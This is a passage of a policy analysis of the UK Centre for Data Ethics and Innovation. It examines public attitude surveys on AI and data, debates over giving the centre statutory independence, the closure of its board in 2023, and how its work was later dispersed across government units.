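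The last row shows the number of people who wrote "scary" as a share of those who gave a valid answer. Together, the figures suggest that attitudes worsened between 2022 and 2023 and then changed little.

People who could explain AI were more optimistic about it than those who could not. Yet the public as a whole did not become more optimistic as more people learned to explain it. Teaching people about AI may therefore reassure them less than the gap between the two groups in any single year suggests.

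DSIT described the tracker as annual, but it seems not to have published a fifth wave in 2025 or 2026.

### Who answered the questions

The online respondents came through Cint, a company that supplies survey participants, and were not a random sample of the public. Savanta set quotas for age, gender, region, ethnic group and social grade, then weighted the answers to match official statistics. This makes the sample resemble the population in those respects, but it cannot correct for differences in attitude. People who sign up for online surveys routinely give companies information about themselves, so they may well be more relaxed about data than other people. The centre's tests of statistical significance do not account for this.

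The telephone interviews were meant to reach people whom an online survey misses. In Wave 1, the respondents were all white and had an average age of 71. The centre set no quotas for that wave and did not weight the results. It began weighting them in Wave 2 and warned readers not to compare the two waves. In Wave 2, only 47% of telephone respondents would share their ethnicity for a fairness check, but that figure comes from 69 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

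What people say about sharing data may also differ from what they do. Social media companies came last in the conjoint experiment, but most Wave 1 respondents used social media most days. The CDEI suggested that people might be resigned to sharing data as a condition of using a service.

### The 2026 survey

DSIT has since started the Public Engagement Survey, which has a much better sample, and published the first results on 16 July 2026 (DSIT, 2026). Verian, the research firm that runs it for DSIT, wrote to 83,694 addresses drawn at random from the Royal Mail's list. Up to four people aged 16 or over at each address could reply online, and a paper version was available. Fieldwork ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and produced 30,698 usable responses. Only 25% of households took part, so those who replied may still differ from those who did not.

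Almost all respondents (97%) were aware of AI, and 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months. The most common perceived benefit was easier access to information or advice (47%), but 74% were concerned that the information might be inaccurate. Respondents also worried about privacy and security (69%) and job losses (63%). Only 3% had no concerns, and 11% saw no benefits.

About 80% of people also agreed that legislation was needed to make AI safer, and 71% that it was needed to reduce bias. These answers suggest that the public would not accept assurance as a replacement for regulation.

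This survey cannot be treated as the tracker's missing fifth wave, because the results of the two do not form a single series. In 2024, 44% of people in the tracker agreed that collecting and analysing data is good for society, while 64% in the new survey agreed with almost the same statement. Trust in social media companies to keep data safe was lower in the new survey, at 18%, than in the tracker in 2022, at 30%. Opinion may have changed in the meantime, but the new survey also recruited people differently, included 16- and 17-year-olds and asked different sets of questions. Since some results are higher and others lower, no simple adjustment would make them comparable.

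The results on AI's effect on society are especially easy to misread. In both 2023 and 2026, 58% of people gave a score between 4 and 7, but the tracker's scale ran from 0 to 10 and the new scale runs from 1 to 10, so the same score does not mean quite the same thing.

### Would assurance raise trust?

Dunn's argument holds only if distrust stops people from using technology or sharing data, and the evidence for that is mixed. People use social media despite distrusting the companies behind it, and chatbot use rose between 2023 and 2024 while "scary" remained the most common word for AI. But among online respondents to the DSIT survey who had not recently used generative AI, 33% said privacy or security worries put them off, and 31% cited doubts about accuracy. Good assurance might win some of these people over, but it would probably do less for the largest group, the 44% who preferred to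 do things without AI.

The best evidence that independent checking would help is that respondents in Wave 2 preferred expert review to self-assessment. But this preference concerned data sharing, and approving a request to share data is a different job from auditing an AI system. In the same wave, 61% said they would be more comfortable sharing data for fairness checks if a "dedicated and trusted organisation" kept it secure. This is weak evidence, because the question assumed that people would trust the organisation.

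The CDEI came closest to testing assurance in Wave 3, with a conjoint experiment on uses of AI. Half the respondents saw each use with a risk, such as the theft of personal information. The other half saw the same risk with a safeguard, such as a statement that steps would be taken to keep the information secure. The AI's purpose accounted for over 60% of people's choices, with cancer detection the most popular use. Most risks had less influence when paired with a safeguard, and the CDEI concluded that clear and effective safeguards can reduce the effect of risks on the public's appetite for AI.

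However, the safeguards in the scenarios were promised but not checked, and assurance adds that checking. People who saw safeguards saw them in both scenarios of every pair. The experiment therefore shows that risks mattered less to them when they chose between two uses of AI, but it cannot show that they became more willing to accept either.

In Wave 4's conjoint experiment, people chose between data-sharing scenarios that each included a safeguard. The organisations sharing and receiving the data accounted for over 70% of their choices, and the type of safeguard for only 15%. When the data was anonymous, people chose 76% of the scenarios in which the NHS received it, and 29% of those in which big technology companies did. The most and least popular safeguards were less than six percentage points apart. Because every scenario had a safeguard, the experiment didn't test whether people prefer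 having one to having none. When Wave 1 offered "no rules" as an option, people tended to avoid it.

The same problem undermines DSIT's conclusion that anonymity matters little. Half the respondents saw only anonymous data and half saw only identifiable data, so nobody could choose between them. In Wave 2, respondents could choose, and anonymity mattered more than any other factor in the experiment.

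The finding that the organisation itself matters is more secure, because answers to the ordinary survey questions also support it. Between 2023 and 2024, general trust in the government rose from 31% to 38%, and trust in it to keep data safe rose by six points to 48%. Savanta did the 2024 interviews in the weeks after a general election brought in a new government, and the change of government is a more likely cause of these rises than any improvement in data security.

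If people judge data practices by reputation, a good audit may do little to raise trust in a company they already distrust. It might do more if they trust the auditor, as DSIT's focus groups suggested. In Wave 4 of the tracker, 67% of respondents trusted regulators to act in their best interest. The tracker has no comparable figure for private assurance firms.

Researchers could test directly, without much difficulty, whether assurance produces justified trust. They could describe the same recruitment tool to three randomly chosen groups, telling one that its developer vouches for it, another that an independent auditor has passed it, and the third that the auditor has failed it. If assurance produces justified trust, the group told of the pass should trust the tool more than the group given only the developer's word, and the group told of the failure should trust it least. None of the four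 survey waves included such a comparison.

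## Whether the centre should have been independent in law

The centre was part of the government, including when it surveyed the public's trust in the government. In 2018 ministers promised to put it on a statutory footing, so that an Act of Parliament would establish it and set out its functions. They dropped the plan in the statement that named Dunn as interim chair, on the grounds that a body helping organisations to carry out policy did not need statutory status.

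This was a reasonable argument about the centre's new work. But ministers had chosen that work. They also ended the centre's separate reporting to Parliament, which had never depended on a statute. Later events suggest that a statute would have made the centre harder to dismantle, though perhaps no more influential.

### Five kinds of independence

People who debated the centre's independence often meant different things by it. A basis in statute protects a body because ministers must go back to Parliament to abolish it or change its functions. Distance from a department depends on who employs the body's staff, controls its budget and appoints its leaders. Freedom to publish means being able to release findings without a minister's permission. A duty to report to Parliament gives MPs a regular account of the body's work. Regulatory power is the power to make rules for others and enforce them.

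In June 2018, ministers proposed putting the centre on a statutory footing without giving it regulatory power. In DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018), they called a statutory footing critical to the centre's "long-term capacity, independence and authority". They ruled out a regulatory role because the UK already had a strong network of regulators whom the centre could advise. If the centre turned out to need the power to request information from companies or departments, granting it might require further legislation.

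Even with a statute, the centre would have stayed fairly close to the government. DCMS would sponsor it, and the chair would answer to the Secretary of State for its performance. The department intended these arrangements as the starting point for the statutory body too. It mentioned an arm's length body, which operates at some distance from its parent department, but this needed separate approval.

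| | The 2018 plan | From September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | Yes, after a trial period | None |
| Distance from DCMS | Some: staff report to the board, but its chair answers to the minister | Less: the board supports a team of officials |
| Freedom to publish | Reports public by default | Board has no final say over publications |
| Reporting to Parliament | Annual report and a periodic review of the field | Only as part of DCMS |
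| Regulatory power | None | None |

### How the promise was withdrawn

In November 2018 Jeremy Wright, the new Secretary of State, published the government's response to the consultation. More than 100 organisations and individuals had replied. Support for a statute was strong, and respondents widely agreed that it should come only after a trial period. A smaller number feared that it would make the regulatory system more confusing.

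Wright kept the promise and added two safeguards that did not need an Act of Parliament. The government would respond to the centre's substantive recommendations within six months, and the centre would write an annual report for the Secretary of State to lay before Parliament. Under the draft terms of reference in June, the centre was expected to report regularly to Parliament itself, but the final version left this out.

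In February 2019 Taylor told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that a statutory footing would not make "the blindest bit of difference", because the board would act independently anyway (*Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2019). He still thought it right in principle to secure an advisory body's independence in law. Until the centre had that legal protection, he said, the board's independence depended on the behaviour of its members, who had to approve the work programme that the centre agreed with the minister each year.

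The Labour MP Darren Jones, who had tried and failed to put the centre into the Data Protection Bill, asked what Taylor could do if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate. Taylor said his only power was to say publicly that it had refused. He left open whether the centre should eventually report to the Secretary of State or to Parliament. He hoped for progress on legislation early in 2020, and Research Professional News (2019) reported that a lack of parliamentary time ruled out anything sooner.

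The following month, the CDEI said in its first strategy that it was in a "pre-statutory phase", in which it would test how it worked and gather evidence on the powers and funding it needed.

By February 2020 Taylor sounded keener on a statutory footing. According to Policy Connect (2020), a think tank that runs a parliamentary group on data analytics, he stressed that this was important and said it would allow the centre to inquire into various subjects. He also called the centre a "meta-regulator", which was confusing because nobody proposed to give it regulatory powers.

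That September, ministers still seemed to favour giving the centre statutory status. DCMS's *UK National Data Strategy consultation* asked how this would "support the CDEI to deliver its remit", taking for granted that it would.

The question was still open on 27 January 2021, when Dowden, by then Secretary of State, joined an online meeting of the centre's board. According to the minutes, he praised the centre's work and saw a key role for it in helping the government deliver its data strategy. The board encouraged him to keep supporting and funding the centre. After he left, Dunn told the board that outside consultants were preparing recommendations on the centre's future role and structure. Some members, whom the minutes do not name, then argued for a statutory body, perhaps answerable to Parliament, which they thought would give the centre permanence and authority.

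Dunn seems never to have said publicly what she thought about the centre's status. The minutes include her description of the consultants' project but no opinion on a statute. In her farewell post she called the centre "a key part of DCMS", which accurately described its position but doesn't show whether she approved of it.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Supporting new approaches to enable trustworthy data sharing and improve data access* (May 2021) said that DCMS would soon release more detail on the centre's functions and status. The department was also recruiting a new chair and board, according to Computer Weekly's *Government response to National Data Strategy consultation*.

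On 10 September, Whittingdale said that the centre's status as an expert committee was "adequate" for its new objectives, and that the government was not planning to put it on a statutory footing "at this time". Parliament would scrutinise the centre as it would any other part of DCMS. He cited the consultation in support of the centre's new role but did not say what respondents had thought about its status. At least one of them, Policy Connect, had supported a statutory footing.

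### The case for a statute

Supporters of a statute argued, in effect, that a data ethics adviser must sometimes tell the government unwelcome things, that this is hard while ministers control the adviser, and that a law would protect the adviser.

Government clearly needs advice it may not welcome, because public bodies use algorithms in decisions that matter a great deal to people. In their joint response to the 2018 consultation, the British Academy and Royal Society expected the centre's work to cause disagreement and even conflict. They had earlier argued that a body overseeing data governance should be independent of government, industry, universities and civil society. The parliamentary group that Policy Connect runs wanted Parliament to oversee the centre to protect citizens' rights.

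Legal independence alone would not have been enough for some of this work. At the 2019 hearing, Jones described academics who had reviewed the ethics of a police force's predictive software. They received a document with almost everything blacked out because the suppliers considered their algorithms commercially sensitive. They needed the power to see the documents. An Act could have granted it, but the 2018 proposal did not include it. Taylor's answer was to work with regulators that already had such powers, such as the Information Commissioner's Office.

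The evidence that ministerial control silences advisers is mixed. The centre had no statutory basis, but under Taylor its board recommended a regulator for online targeting, and under Dunn it published figures showing that trust in the government had fallen. Taylor was right that people can act independently without legal protection. But his argument depended on who sat on the board and what they could refuse to approve, both of which ministers controlled.

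The Secretary of State approved the CDEI's terms of reference for 2021 to 2023 and, under them, appointed the chair, any deputy or interim chair, and the members. The board could help set priorities, but it was not responsible for spending the budget or giving final approval to publications. Any dispute that officials could not settle with the board went to a senior DCMS official, and the Secretary of State could then decide what the officials must do. The first board, by contrast, had been accountable for the centre's work.

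The terms gave members some protection. Members sat in a personal capacity, received payment, and could speak to the media if they made clear that their views were their own. The centre also had to publish summaries of the board's formal meetings. But the Secretary of State could revise the terms at any time.

A statute would not necessarily have changed who made the appointments. Ministers also appoint the chair of Ofcom, which is a statutory regulator. How far an Act protects a body's independence depends on its provisions for matters such as dismissal, funding and publication, and the 2018 proposal included little on the first two. The British Academy and Royal Society made the useful suggestion that regulators should have a duty to consult the centre and take account of its recommendations, if experience showed that regulators would otherwise ignore it.

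Parliament would also have needed to know what the centre was for. Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"* reported that the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, supported a statute to safeguard the centre's independence. But the committee found the centre's roles and functions unclear, and outsiders surveyed for the centre were still uncertain about its status and role in January 2021. This uncertainty was a good reason to delay legislation, although drafting a bill would also have forced ministers to define the centre's purpose.

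The best argument for a statute is that the centre lost safeguards that ministers had introduced without one. The board's accountability for the centre's work and the annual report to Parliament both gave the centre real independence, but because neither was set out in an Act, ministers could remove them without asking Parliament.

### The government's case

Whittingdale argued that the centre's new job was to work with organisations to test and refine ways of governing data and AI. This argument has some merit, because a police force or bank that wants help with a project needs expertise, and it matters little to them whether the experts work for a statutory body. An Act passed in 2019 might also have tied the centre to functions that soon needed changing, and even the British Academy and Royal Society warned it against locking itself into ways of working.

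The later history of the algorithmic transparency standard also supports his argument. Former board members complained in 2023 that few public bodies had adopted it, but it now sets out what government departments must disclose about the algorithms they use, according to the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026). Officials inside the government eventually made one of the centre's main projects compulsory for departments, even though the centre never had a statute.

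However, the argument only works if the centre had no other job that called for independence. Whittingdale also wanted it to "build the foundations for public trust", and people who distrust the government may not be reassured by a body that ministers direct. Ministers had redefined the centre's job, but the state's own use of algorithms still needed independent scrutiny. In 2022 a House of Lords committee called for a separate national body to scrutinise new technologies in policing, with "independence, resources, and statutory underpinning", according to SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies*.

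His case was weakest on reporting to Parliament. A body that delivers projects can report once a year as easily as one that writes reviews, and arguably has more concrete results to report. MPs could still question the centre's staff, as they did in June 2022, but they now had to take the initiative.

### The end of the board

Lawrence was still interim chair when the board closed on 9 September 2023. The government did not announce the closure publicly, and the news came from The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. Lawrence told The Record he had "strong suspicions" about the closure but nobody had discussed it with him beforehand. Another member had expected the board to continue, but around August officials told members it would end.

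The word "sacks" is too strong, because the terms of reference gave members two years, with the option of a third, and the board closed one day short of two years after Whittingdale's statement. DSIT replied that the appointments had been for a fixed term and that it was now drawing on a broader group of experts without a formal board. But the fixed term does not explain why the government neither extended the appointments nor replaced the members. A former member said in Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* (2023) that the board could certainly have continued.

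DSIT's new arrangement was more flexible, since officials could choose a specialist for each project, but outside experts advised only when officials asked. A board that meets regularly can raise subjects that officials would rather avoid, and its published minutes record some of the discussion.

Some former members connected the closure with the government's growing interest in catastrophic risks from AI. Ministers were preparing for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November and had given a new taskforce on advanced AI £100 million. One former member suggested it was easier to focus on future dangers than on the details of how public bodies were already using AI. This may describe the government's priorities, but it is not evidence that ministers closed the board to avoid criticism. Former members spoke well of the centre's staff, and several, including Lawrence, contributed to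 a friendly farewell post that September.

If an Act had created the board, ministers would have needed Parliament's approval to abolish it and would have had to give their reasons. They could still have cut its budget, left seats empty or ignored its advice. A former senior official told The Record that staff had originally assumed the centre would get a statutory footing or arm's length status. But a statute would not have resolved the official's main complaint, which was that after four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state the government was no longer "invested in what we were doing".

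### Where the work went

On 6 February 2024 the centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a name meant "to more accurately reflect its mission", according to DSIT's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*. The new name dropped "ethics", and DSIT now described the former centre as a directorate, which is a division of a department. A later minister, Murray, told Parliament that the new name had not changed the centre's remit (*Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2025). This is plausible, because the larger change had come in 2021.

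The unit lasted less than a year under that name. In January 2025 the government divided its staff among three parts of DSIT (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology*, 2025). Public sector work, including algorithmic transparency, went to the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the government's shared digital services. AI assurance went to the AI Opportunities Unit, and the public attitudes team joined the staff working on digital inclusion.

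In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT as well. Under the *Machinery of Government changes*, GDS moved to an expanded DCMS, so some of the centre's former work may now be back in the department where it began. AI strategy, public-sector adoption of AI and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, where Jones had wanted to put the centre.

The closest thing to a successor to the board is the Responsible AI Advisory Panel at the Government Digital Service (GDS), which first met on 2 March 2026, two and a half years after the board closed. Lawrence is a member, according to GDS. The panel has less formal standing than the old board. GDS's terms for it, in *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025), describe an informal group of unpaid members who serve for an initial year, give an hour or two a month and report to a junior minister. The panel covers the government's own use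 of AI but not private firms.

On the other hand, the panel develops its own work programme, in discussion with the minister, and can review government AI projects in detail. Its chair, Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data, has promised an independent final report. She has also written that the panel is "not a governance body" and cannot give assurance that public bodies are using AI responsibly. Unless the panel has moved since July, it belongs to a different department from the one responsible for the public sector's adoption of AI.
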